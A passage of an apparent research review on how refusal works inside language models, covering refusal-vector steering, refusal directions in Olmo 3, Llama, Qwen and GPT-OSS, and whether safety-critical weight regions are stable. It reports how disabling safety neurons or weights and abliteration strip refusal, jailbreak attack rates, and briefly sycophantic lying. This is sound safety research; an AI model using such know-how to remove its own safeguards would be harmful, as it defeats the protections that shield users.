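| Gemma, reasoning SFT | recognition | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Gemma, reasoning SFT | execution | 38.0% → 32.8% | 41.0% → 40.5% |
| Qwen, SFT | recognition | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
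| Qwen, SFT | execution | 31.2% → 20.4% | 58.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | recognition | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | execution | 18.8% → 8.4% | 57.0% → 56.5% |
| Qwen, reasoning SFT | both (they overlap) | 32.4% → 30.8% | 64.5% → 59.0% |

Gemma keeps its accuracy whichever layers the researchers add the vector to. Qwen keeps its accuracy when they steer execution layers but loses much of it when they steer recognition layers. The researchers conclude that recognition layers are consistently the better place to strengthen refusal, but Qwen after ORPO is an exception. Steering its execution layers reduces attack success by 10.4 points without lowering accuracy, while steering its recognition layers reduces attack success by 8.8 points and lowers accuracy by 15.5 points.

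### Shared MLPs or a stronger push

The proposed explanation for Llama's collapse is that refusal and factual knowledge overlap in its MLPs. Steering changes the input to those MLPs, so the model can no longer recall facts. On this account, refusal and factual knowledge are separate in Gemma.

The circuit results don't fit this well. Qwen relies on MLPs under every method, so it should be at least as fragile as Llama, but it tolerates moderate steering. Llama's accuracy also collapses faster after SFT, where the leading component is an attention head, than after reasoning SFT, where it is an MLP.

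The accuracy figures are weak evidence about knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%, and Llama after ORPO scores barely above that before any steering. An accuracy of 0% is far below guessing, which means the model has stopped giving usable answers. It may be producing nonsense or refusing the questions, which steering toward refusal should eventually cause.

Differences in effective steering strength could explain much of the contrast between families, because the same α has a stronger effect in a model whose residual stream has smaller values. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) matched the size of a steering vector to the residual stream in two models and needed a strength of 2 in Llama and up to 60 in a Qwen compressed to 4 bits. Compression explains most of that difference, but an uncompressed Qwen would still have needed about 7.

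If that ratio held here, α = 5 in Llama would be about as strong as α = 17 or 18 in Qwen. When the researchers steer recognition layers in Qwen after SFT, accuracy is 59.5% at α = 10, 48.5% at 15 and 30.0% at 20, so the two models may break down at a similar relative steering strength. The conversion is rough because the ratio also depends on the layer and on how the researchers scaled v.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) also used different weights to reach comparable safety with another steering method, 3.0 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.1 in Llama 3 8B. For this reason, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength as a fraction of each internal state's length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) found that these lengths vary much more in Gemma 2 9B than in Llama or Qwen, so in Gemma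 a fixed α may not even have the same relative strength from one prompt to the next.

The size of the added vector may also explain the advantage of recognition layers. For each layer, the paper defines v as the refusal direction divided by the average length of the internal states, so v is longest where the direction is longest relative to those states. The researchers chose the recognition layers by the same criterion. If they used v in this form, the relative push would be stronger in those layers than in the execution layers at the same α.

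The choice of layer can distort a comparison even when the steering strength is right. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered models toward concepts such as Paris. With one fixed layer and relative strength, the share of concepts that passed their test varied from 25% to 88% across Qwen3 models, with no clear trend by size. When they chose the layer and strength for each model on separate examples, the range was 71% to 100%.

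It is fairer to compare the models by how much accuracy each loses for a given gain in safety. By that measure, Gemma and Qwen look alike. Steering cuts attack success from 36.0% to 17.2% in Gemma after reasoning SFT, and from 32.8% to 15.6% in Qwen after SFT at α = 10, with almost no change in accuracy in either. Nguyen and colleagues do not report attack success for the steered Llama models, so Llama can't be compared this way. Tests at smaller values of α, such as 0.5 or 1, might show that Llama too can become safer before its accuracy drops.

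### The three-way trade-off

From these results, Nguyen and colleagues propose that safety training should have three properties. Refusal should be distributed, so that an attacker can't remove it by disabling a few components. It should be separable from general ability, so that steering toward safety doesn't damage other skills. And developers should be able to correct it with small, local edits. They find that none of the three methods provides all three properties, and call this an alignment trilemma.

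The word suggests that gaining one property means losing another, but nine models can't establish that. The paper sets no thresholds for the properties, and some of the failures it lists don't concern them. It lists the extra computation needed to write out reasoning as a failure of reasoning SFT, and over-refusal as a failure of ORPO, although separability is defined by loss of ability under steering, not by over-refusal.

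The link between distributed refusal and resistance to attack is also weak. Nguyen and colleagues argue that role-play and similar attacks succeed after SFT because refusal is concentrated in attention heads. But they found no such concentration in Gemma after SFT, where these attacks succeed 50–60% of the time, about as often as in Llama. Qwen is most vulnerable to encoded text, which they attribute to its reliance on MLPs. But its base model already answered more than 70% of encoded requests, so the weakness probably predates the circuits that safety training produced.

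Correctability received the least testing. The local edits steered one attention head in Llama and one in each of two Gemma models. In Llama, the steering code disrupted the output even at strength 0. The researchers did not try a local edit in Qwen, where the layer 32 MLP was the obvious target. These failures are stronger evidence about steering single heads than about local corrections in general.

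Yu and colleagues had more success with a local change to the weights. They searched each starting model for a small set of MLP neurons that supports refusal, then restricted safety training to those neurons, which changed less than 1% of the weights. With SFT, attack success on HarmBench fell from 50% to 6% in Llama, from 34% to 7% in Qwen and from 40% to 3% in Mistral, while MMLU accuracy moved by at most half a point. Training a random set of the same number of neurons also helped, but less in all three models when they averaged over four seeds.

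After restricted training, Llama still answered 62% of the harmful requests in XSTest, compared with 64.5% before training. Its low over-refusal may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to answer borderline requests. Independent searches of the same Llama checkpoint also found sets of neurons that overlapped by only 26%, so refusal does not depend on one unique set.

Separability may also depend on the steering method. *AlphaSteer* (2025) learns a correction that is close to zero on harmless inputs and points toward refusal on harmful ones. It reports much better safety without losing general ability. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) removed 90–99% of the entries in refusal vectors and kept most of their effect. Llama might keep its accuracy if steered with a vector that leaves most of the residual stream unchanged.

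Gemma after ORPO comes closer to having all three properties than the trilemma implies. The patching results show no dominant component, and accuracy stays between 44% and 47% under steering in either direction. Steering away from refusal cuts over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success rises only from 3.2% to 4.0%. However, that correction uses five whole layers, so it isn't a small, local edit. The one attempt at a smaller edit, on a single head, slightly raised over-refusal.

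## What the refusal decision reads in OLMo, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

A base model already contains a good deal of information about harm and wrongdoing. Post-training could produce refusal by connecting that information to a stock reply, or it could build something mostly new. Du and colleagues found that a base model's refusal direction has little effect in its post-trained descendant, which suggests something new, though the base model's truth direction carries over almost perfectly. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, a September 2026 study by Orion Reblitz-Richardson, examines which information the refusal decision "reads", meaning information that changes the decision when it is changed. In Olmo 3, refusal seems to depend more on signs of harm than on broader moral content. The other three models in the study don't clearly share this pattern.

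### Directions that carry over from the base model

The truthfulness direction is the difference between a model's average internal states on true and false statements. Du and colleagues used the base model's direction to classify statements as true or false based on the post-trained model's internal states. On six sets of statements, the base direction's accuracy was within 4 percentage points of that of the post-trained model's own direction in Llama 3.1 8B, and within 5 points in Mistral 7B. The base direction was also about as good as the post-trained model's own direction at flipping the post-trained model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

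Internal states that encode factual knowledge usually worked when moved from the base model into the post-trained model, but often failed when moved the other way. Post-training therefore seems to keep the old representations usable while adding new ones that the base model can't use.

The truthfulness result comes from plain statements, such as which country a city is in. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) also tested sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They trained classifiers on four other kinds of true and false statements and applied them to these lies. In both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, the base model's classifier ranked an honest answer above a lie 74% of the time, where chance is 50%. After post-training, this fell to 62% for the 70B model and 59% for the 8B model. Qwen models showed a similar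 decline, so post-training does change how models represent some kinds of falsehood.

For refusal, Du and colleagues added a direction to a model's internal states and counted how many of 100 harmless requests it then refused.

| Post-trained model | No direction added | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% |
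| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT (Llama) | 1% | 100% | 85% |

Tülu 3 is the exception. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT left it prone to refuse, and that DPO reduced this tendency in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. But the Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 and Meta trained the Instruct model separately from the same base model, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of DPO.

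Tülu's direction also made the Instruct model refuse 98% of the harmless requests. Post-training by two developers therefore produced refusal directions that are at least partly interchangeable, although neither resembles the base model's. The developers may have taught similar refusals, or the base model may limit where a refusal direction can form.

The evidence for Qwen is mixed. The opposite test measures how much refusals of harmful requests depend on a direction. In Qwen, the base model's direction mattered almost as much as the chat model's own, while in Gemma it mattered little.

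Part of the poor transfer may come from how the researchers computed the base direction. The Llama base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its "refusal direction" came mostly from comparing harmless requests with harmful ones that the model answered. It may represent harm rather than refusal. *HARC* (2026) found that directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers also used an improvised chat format for the base models, and in Llama the best direction came from a different token in the base model than in the Instruct model.

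Nguyen and colleagues found that all three of their training methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, so the change after post-training isn't specific to one training method.

### What Olmo 3 inherits from pretraining

Olmo 3 7B has public checkpoints from throughout its training, so Reblitz-Richardson could follow moral and refusal representations as they formed. To find the moral representations, Reblitz-Richardson compared the model's average internal states on moral and neutral texts from three datasets: everyday stories, fables and short ethical judgments. The three resulting directions span what the paper calls the moral subspace.

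After 1,000 steps of pretraining, this subspace already has a cosine similarity of 0.869 to its final pretrained form, and the similarity reaches 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotates the subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine similarity of 0.757 with the base model's subspace, and DPO and reinforcement learning do not move it further. A model 1,000 steps into pretraining can hardly distinguish right from wrong, so the high early similarity suggests that part of the subspace reflects vocabulary.

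The refusal direction has only a weak precursor in the base model. Reblitz-Richardson computed the direction from 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts in the base and post-trained models, and the cosine between the two results was 0.155. That is about twice the upper end of the range for comparable random directions (0.070), but it corresponds to an angle of 81 degrees. Directions computed from separate halves of the prompts were almost identical, so noise doesn't explain the difference. The precursor didn't move closer to the later refusal direction during the last stage of pretraining, when the cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

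The study's contrast between 0.155 and 0.999 exaggerates the difference, because the 0.999 compares a late pretraining checkpoint with the end of pretraining, while the 0.155 compares models before and after post-training. When the moral subspace is also compared before and after post-training, the figure is 0.757. That is still far above 0.155, but Reblitz-Richardson averages moral directions over ordinary words and takes refusal directions from a chat-template token, whose role the model largely learns in post-training. Computing a harm direction from the words of the request in both models would make the comparison fairer.

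*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) provides some independent support from a smaller model, comparing the released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. The base model rarely refused and had almost no working refusal direction. The SFT checkpoint had one, and it stayed closely aligned with the final model's direction through DPO and reinforcement learning.

Labunets also suggests that the direction may arise partly from teaching a model to begin its reply with words such as "I'm sorry". A small training step toward the first word of a refusal moved the model's internal states along the refusal direction, while a step toward a compliant reply or random English words moved them the opposite way. The test used one finished 1B model, so it doesn't show that the original training worked the same way.

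Pretraining can still influence refusal even when the refusal direction is mostly new. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, refusal survived DPO better when pretraining had ended on safety text rather than web text. The two versions of OLMo 2 1B differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining, about 1% of the total, and refused almost equally often after SFT. The gap was largest on the harmful XSTest requests, where DPO reduced refusals by 36 points in the safety-text version and by 52 points in the web-text version.

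The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of them. Mathematics, educational text, and general writing about values and AI behavior gave little or no protection. The safety text also had to come last.

### The last token of the prompt

Because the first word of a reply usually shows whether a model will refuse, Reblitz-Richardson studies the decision at the last token of the prompt, a fixed marker from the chat template. Internal states at this token vary in surprisingly few ways. The measure is the participation ratio, an estimate of the effective number of dimensions:

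PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the internal states along one of their main directions. If ten directions share the variance equally, the ratio is 10. If one direction has 90% of the variance and another has 10%, the ratio is 1.2.

| Model | Effective dimensions at the last prompt token | Effective dimensions within the request |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 14.7 | 40–63 |
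| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8.6 | 33–42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.2 | 27–97 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 9.4 | – |

The figure for GPT-OSS rises to 12.8 if every entry of the residual stream is first scaled to the same variance. All four models therefore have roughly 8 to 15 effective dimensions at this token, although their residual streams have thousands of entries. Part of this narrowness is expected because the token is the same in every prompt, so the internal states can differ only through what attention brings in from the request. Measuring other template tokens after the request would show how much of the narrowness is related to the refusal decision.

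Because the dimension is low, a small overlap between the refusal direction and the moral subspace is also unreliable evidence that refusal has little to do with morality. At Olmo 3's last prompt token, even known moral directions had only 40–47% of their length in the span of the others, while the upper range for random directions was 56%. Reblitz-Richardson concludes in a companion paper, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), that a low overlap at this token can't show that moral content is absent.

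At the last prompt token, the directions for refusing a request and for judging an action wrong have a cosine of 0.10 in Olmo 3, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the low values in Olmo 3 and Llama as active separation of the two decisions. These values are compatible with separate decisions, but they don't show that training pushed the two apart, because two random directions in a space of 15 dimensions have a cosine between -0.10 and 0.10 nearly 30% of the time.

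Cosines can also mislead in a way that depends on the model family. Within the text of a request, one entry of the residual stream accounts for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5 7B and 32% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Olmo 3, the largest share is 1.4%. A dominant entry can make unrelated directions look alike. Two of Qwen's moral directions had a cosine of 0.90 before Reblitz-Richardson scaled the entries to equal variance. Raw cosines might therefore suggest that the families represent morality differently when the real difference is one very large entry. This problem is also a reason to give Du and colleagues' transfer tests more weight than their cosines.

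### Exchanging information between matched requests

To test causally what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson built pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless. For example, one might ask for help embezzling an employer's money and the other for help managing it honestly. The test is a form of activation patching. It moves part of the internal state from one request's run into the other's and measures the shift along the refusal direction at the last prompt token. Moving only the part that lies in a chosen set of directions S shows how much of the full effect those directions carry:

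R(S) = (shift when only S is exchanged) / (shift when everything is exchanged)

In the first 23 pairs, exchanging everything shifted the refusal measure by 0.0833. Exchanging only the harm direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests, shifted it by 0.0261, or 31% of the full shift (R = 0.31). Three random directions gave a shift of 0.0005, less than 1% of the full shift.

Reblitz-Richardson made the same measurement for moral judgment, using a direction that separates approval from disapproval. The main experiment used 42 pairs and gradually widened the set of moral directions.

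| Moral directions exchanged | Share of refusal effect | Share of judgment effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 8 | 22% | 59% |
| 16 | 24% | 66% |

Adding moral content beyond three directions accounted for more of the effect on judgment but not on refusal. The harm direction alone accounted for 33% of the refusal effect, slightly more than all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Olmo 3's refusal depends on harm rather than broad moral content. This loosely fits the pretraining experiment on OLMo 2, where text about harmful requests protected refusal but general writing about values didn't.

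The experiment is stronger evidence that the refusal decision doesn't depend on broad moral content than that it depends only on harm. If one harm direction accounts for a third of the effect, something else in the requests accounts for the other two thirds. That could be aspects of harm that a single direction misses, or the topic and wording, which also differ within each pair.

The difference between refusal and judgment is also statistically uncertain. In the main estimate, judgment was 21 points higher than refusal, with a 95% confidence interval from −7 to 39. Reblitz-Richardson calculates that resolving the uncertainty would take about 140 pairs. The plateau for refusal is less uncertain, with an interval of 13–41% for 16 directions, but the result was inconclusive in the 19 newer pairs alone.

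Another limit is that the test measures internal states, not replies. A separate series of requests kept the wording similar while making the user's intent progressively worse. Olmo 3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in that series, which was too few to check whether the internal shifts change what the model does.

Reblitz-Richardson also traced which components produce the refusal signal by layer 16, the middle of the network. The strongest attention head supplied 11.7% of the part of the signal specific to refusal, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of the signal at the last prompt token in Olmo 3 and 30% in Llama. None of Olmo 3's ten strongest heads simply copied a harm signal. So a single direction can summarize refusal even when dozens of components produce it.

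### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

Only Olmo 3 went through the full causal test. Llama and Qwen received shorter versions of the exchange, and GPT-OSS received none. The table includes Olmo 3 at two depths because the results depend on the layer.

| Model | Refusal effect from moral directions | Refusal effect from harm alone | Judgment effect from moral directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, layer 16 | 24% | 33% | 66% |
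| Olmo 3 7B, layer 12 | 43% | – | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | 85% | 59% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 38% | 66% |

In Llama, moral directions accounted for about the same share of the effect on refusal as of the effect on judgment, and clearly more than harm alone did. A separate test by Reblitz-Richardson also links refusal to moral judgment in Llama. Disabling the refusal direction lowered the model's accuracy on 48 moral questions from 75% to 60%, while disabling random directions left it at about 75%. In Olmo 3 and Qwen, disabling the refusal direction lowered accuracy no more than disabling random directions could.

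It is less certain that Llama's refusal depends on moral content as such. Four directions built from harmful requests captured 21% of the moral directions that drive its refusal, but four directions built from positive and negative sentiment captured 24%. Some of what looks like broad moral content may be the emotional tone of the request.

Reblitz-Richardson used layer 12 for Llama because the refusal decision seems largely settled by layer 16. At layer 16, swapping in harmful content still increased the refusal signal, but swapping it out had no clear effect, whereas swapping it out at layers 8, 12 and 14 reduced the signal. If the decision is settled this early, the late components that Nguyen and colleagues identified probably just carry it out.

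The choice of layer also weakens the contrast between the families. Olmo 3's gap between judgment and refusal is 42 points at layer 16 but only 10 at layer 12. Qwen's gap is 12 points, which Reblitz-Richardson considers unresolved because the interval runs from −4 to 25 and the test used only 19 pairs. By that standard, Olmo 3's result at layer 12 looks unresolved too. Llama still stands out at the same depth, since moral directions carry 85% of its refusal effect, compared with 43% of Olmo 3's.

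Qwen probably falls between the two. Its refusal decision depends on more than the single harm direction, but the data can't show whether it depends on moral content as broadly as judgment does.

The evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational. Its refusal and harm directions are almost identical at the end of the request, with a cosine of 0.977, but Reblitz-Richardson computed them from overlapping sets of prompts. Within the model's written reasoning, where the overlap is smaller, refusal has a cosine of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace.

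No single direction carries refusal in GPT-OSS. Disabling the direction from the end of the prompt changed only 4% of refusals, and disabling the one from the last reasoning token changed none. Disabling a direction averaged over the reasoning mostly made the output incoherent. This may be because GPT-OSS reasons before it answers, so it doesn't make its final decision at the end of the prompt. When Reblitz-Richardson began the model's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused in all seven cases.

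Reblitz-Richardson suggests that refusals based on fewer directions may be easier to reverse, but this idea rests on three models that differ in developer, size, training data and use of reasoning. Release date offers no simple explanation for the differences either. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, found that refusal has not become uniformly harder to remove in newer Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral models, and that the result depends on which two releases are compared. Repeating the exchange test on the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Olmo 3 would be more informative, because they share a base model and differ mainly in post-training.

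## Whether different datasets identify the same safety weights

To protect refusal during later fine-tuning, a developer needs to know which weights it depends on. Several groups have published methods for finding a safety region, a set of weights, neurons or layers said to be responsible for a model's safe behavior. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether four of these methods select the same region when the harmful requests used in the search change. The regions from ten datasets overlapped only partly, and Li and colleagues suggest that a well-defined safety region may not exist. Their results don't establish that, because ten regions can share most of their weights and still get a low overlap score.

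### How the four methods score importance

SNIP and Wanda score single weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, borrowed both scores from research on shrinking networks. For a weight w, they are:

SNIP = |w · ∂L/∂w|

Wanda = |w| · ‖x‖

L is the model's loss on a refusal, so SNIP estimates how much that loss would change if w became zero. In Wanda, x is the list of values that w multiplies while the model processes the refusals, and ‖x‖ is its norm. The highest-scoring weights in each matrix, such as the top 1%, form the region.

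*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that Li and colleagues call SafeNeuron. A neuron here means any row or column of an attention or MLP matrix. For each harmful request, the method estimates how much removing a neuron changes the model's internal state. It keeps only the neurons that rank near the top for every request in the dataset.

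NLSR, short for neuron-level safety realignment, searches the two small matrices of a LoRA addition. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, start with LoRA weights from supervised fine-tuning, W₀, and from preference training, Wₐ, and exaggerate the difference between them:

Wₑ = Wₐ + β(Wₐ − W₀)

They then compute a lower-rank version of Wₑ that preserves its output on safety data as well as possible, and select the 20% of entries with the largest absolute values.

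SafeLayer selects whole layers. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) looks for a run of middle layers in which the internal states for harmful and harmless requests begin to separate. It then adjusts the boundaries of this run by scaling the weights in different ranges of layers and counting how many harmless requests the model refuses.

### Reliability, locality and convergent identifiability

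Li and colleagues set three requirements for a safety region. Reliability means that changing the region changes how safely the model behaves. Locality means that the change leaves other abilities intact. Convergent identifiability means that different sets of harmful requests lead to the same region.

The original papers give good evidence that a small share of neurons or weights matters much more for safety than for general ability. When Zhao and colleagues disabled about 0.5% of neurons in Llama 2 7B Chat, average attack success rose from 4% to 87%, while accuracy on general tests fell by less than 2 points. Disabling the same number of random neurons raised attack success only to 6%. The results for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were similar. Wei and colleagues removed less than 3% of the weights in Llama 2 7B Chat, which raised attack success to nearly 100%, while accuracy stayed above 50%,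 compared with 58% originally.

Researchers had paid much less attention to the third requirement, but Zhao and colleagues compared the safety neurons for English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese and found that they typically overlapped by less than 30%. This is an early sign that the requests affect which neurons the method selects.

### The overlap of ten regions

Li and colleagues measured overlap with intersection over union (IoU). For ten regions S₁ to S₁₀, it is

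IoU = |S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S₁₀| / |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ S₁₀|

The numerator is the number of weights in all ten regions, and the denominator is the number in at least one. The score is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if no weight is in all ten.

They also repeated the calculation after removing the "utility region", the weights that the same method selects for ordinary instructions. The table shows the IoU before and after this step. The ranges for SNIP and Wanda come from different cutoffs for the region.

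| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.29–0.42 → 0.17–0.24 | – | 0.30–0.42 → 0.20–0.26 | 0.35–0.46 → 0.21–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.57–0.72 → 0.27–0.35 | – | 0.56–0.69 → 0.28–0.37 | 0.57–0.69 → 0.26–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.62 → 0.16 | 0.58 → 0.19 | 0.57 → 0.17 | 0.48 → 0.14 |
| NLSR | – | 0.39 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.001 | 0.45 → 0.09 |

Llama 2 13B, tested only with SNIP and Wanda, gave almost the same results as the 7B model. Every IoU before the removal step was between 0.28 and 0.72, except for NLSR on Mistral.

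Nine of the ten datasets are samples from a single collection of harmful questions, PKU-SafeRLHF, and the tenth comes from the method's original paper. With SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B, adding the last of the nine samples to the comparison lowered the IoU by 3.3%, but adding the original paper's dataset last lowered it by 23.7%. The experiment therefore mostly compares two sources of requests. Even so, the nine samples alone had an IoU of only about 0.25 after the utility region was removed, so the difference between sources doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

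Some datasets cover only one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. When SNIP and Wanda used these datasets to identify safety regions, two regions overlapped more if the requests used to find them were closer in meaning, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. These correlations are based on only five categories, and some are not statistically significant. The correlations for SafeNeuron, based on twelve categories, were weaker, at 0.12 to 0.28.

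The score of 0.01 for NLSR on Mistral is hard to interpret because a position in a LoRA matrix has no fixed meaning. Swapping two columns of B and the matching rows of A leaves the product BA unchanged but moves the large entries. Ten training runs could therefore produce nearly the same change to the model but store it in different positions. Comparing the products BA would show whether that happened in Mistral.

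### Chance and a stable core

The observed IoU for SNIP across the ten top-1% regions is 0.29, far higher than chance would produce. If each region were chosen independently at random, a given weight would be in all ten with probability 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, and in at least one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096. The expected IoU would therefore be about 10⁻¹⁹. The layers of Llama 2 7B have roughly 6.5 billion weights in their matrices, so we would expect no weight to appear in all ten regions.

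The IoU can also be 0.29 when all the regions share most of their weights. For example, if each of ten regions has 80 weights common to all ten and 20 that appear in no other region, the intersection has 80 weights and the union has 80 + 10 × 20 = 280, which gives an IoU of 0.29.

The IoU falls as researchers add datasets, even when the core stays the same, because a new dataset can enlarge the union but never the intersection. In this example, it is 0.67 for two regions, 0.44 for five, 0.29 for ten and 0.04 for a hundred. Li and colleagues ask whether the IoU levels off, but the size of the intersection would be a better test because it levels off if there is a stable core.

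The real regions may overlap differently from this example, but because they are all the same size, an IoU of 0.29 means that between 31% and 80% of each region must belong to all ten. The share is 80% if all the remaining weights are in only one region each, and 31% if they are in nine each. At least 20 million weights in Llama 2 7B must therefore be in the top 1% for all ten datasets.

The number of datasets may also explain much of the conflict with *NeST*, in which Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a stable set of safety neurons. They trained a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts and selected the MLP neurons that it weighted most heavily. Neurons selected with two harmful datasets had an average IoU of 0.90 across ten Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma models. If every dataset selected the same core of neurons plus a few of its own, an IoU of 0.90 for two datasets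 would fall to about 0.65 for ten, which is close to Li and colleagues' SafeNeuron result for Llama 2.

Behrouzi and colleagues' test was also easier, because both searches used the same harmless prompts. Changing only the classifier's random seed gave an average IoU of 0.77, which is lower than the IoU from changing the harmful dataset. So part of the disagreement between regions can come from noise in the search.

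A fixed cutoff adds to this noise, because a weight just inside the top 1% for one dataset may fall just outside it for another even when its two scores are nearly the same. Li and colleagues suggest that a safety region might not have a precise boundary. Correlating the scores of all weights between datasets would measure how well the datasets agree without using a cutoff.

### Weights that ordinary tasks also use

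Weights selected using different datasets can easily overlap more than randomly selected weights would, because SNIP and Wanda both multiply by the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset. A weight of 0.2 with an input of length 5 gets the same Wanda score as a weight of 0.01 with an input of length 100, so very large weights will rank highly on almost any text. The datasets for these two methods also pair every request with a short refusal, so the replies are nearly the same in all ten datasets. Some of the shared weights may reflect that stock wording.

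The drop in overlap after removing the utility region suggests that many shared weights are not specific to safety. If 40 of the 80 shared weights in the earlier example also matter for ordinary instructions, and none of the other weights do, removing those 40 leaves 40 shared weights out of 240, and the IoU falls from 0.29 to 0.17. In Llama 2 7B, the IoU for regions found with SNIP fell from 0.29 to between 0.17 and 0.20, depending on how many utility weights Li and colleagues removed. In the example, each of the ten regions still shares two thirds of its remaining weights with all the others.

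When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores, including those that ordinary tasks also use, the average accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat fell from 58% to about 35%. The regions used for safety and for ordinary tasks overlapped less in the MLPs than in attention, so MLP weights may be easier to change without side effects.

Other methods also find shared weights. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* reports that the neurons for safety and helpfulness overlap heavily. According to Li and colleagues, *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that the directions in which alignment changes the weights amplify safe and useful behavior equally, and it found no clear sign of a part that affects only safety.

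This makes sense if refusing a request first requires understanding it. A weight that helps the model understand a question about poison is useful both for refusing that question and for answering one about first aid. A fairer baseline for Li and colleagues' scores would be the IoU of ten regions found with ten sets of ordinary instructions. If that were also about 0.29 for SNIP, the safety regions would be no less stable than other regions the method finds.

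### The layer method

Li and colleagues could reproduce only the first step of SafeLayer. With each of the ten harmful datasets they used, the internal states for harmful and harmless requests began to separate at about the published layers in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B and Phi-3 mini.

The second step, which sets the exact boundary, failed. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so Li and colleagues used keywords and GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 agreed closely with a human rater, but neither method reproduced the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama 2. When they added layers to the scaled range one at a time, refusals peaked several times, at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 for Llama 2 and at layers 13, 16 and 28 for Llama 3, depending partly on the dataset.

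These results support the claim that harmfulness becomes readable within a broad range of layers, but not the claim that a precise block of layers controls refusal. Defenses that freeze the published layers therefore warrant caution.

### Several regions could each work

Even regions with no weights in common could all be reliable. Suppose refusal depends on three neurons in sequence, where the first detects harm, the second carries the signal forward, and the third produces "I'm sorry". Removing any one of them stops the refusal. If each of three datasets identifies a different neuron, the three regions would have an IoU of 0, but all of them would pass the reliability test.

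Training any one of several regions could be enough to add refusal. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, even training only random neurons helped, which suggests that training can store refusal in many places in a model.

Li and colleagues did not test what the regions they found do. A direct test would be to disable the region found with one dataset and measure refusals on requests from another. Disabling only the shared core, and then the same number of weights from outside it, would show which part refusal depends on. If disabling any one of the regions stopped refusals on every dataset, the low overlap would be evidence that the regions are alternatives or successive steps in one process, rather than that the searches failed.

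### Methods, families and copied regions

In Li and colleagues' results, the overlap (IoU) between safety weights identified from different datasets usually depends more on the method than on the model family. At the strictest cutoffs, the IoU ranges from 0.28 to 0.35 across models with SNIP and from 0.55 to 0.57 with Wanda. Within Llama 2 7B, it ranges from 0.29 with SNIP to 0.62 with SafeNeuron. NLSR is the exception, because of its result on Mistral.

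Even the differences between families may partly come from the methods. SafeNeuron keeps the top 1,000 neurons in each key matrix, which has 4,096 outputs in Llama 2 7B, 1,024 in Llama 3 8B and 512 in Qwen2.5 7B. If the neurons it ranks are these outputs, the same setting selects about a quarter of them in Llama 2, nearly all in Llama 3 and all in Qwen2.5.

IoU measures only how consistent a method is, not whether it finds weights that matter. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared methods by adding random noise to the top 1% of weights each one identified, in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*. Their own score, ESI, estimates how much a typical change in a weight would alter the safety rating of the model's replies. The table gives attack success on HarmBench.

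| Weights that receive noise | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen3 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15.3% | 16.2% | 3.2% |
| random | 15.6% | 16.9% | 3.5% |
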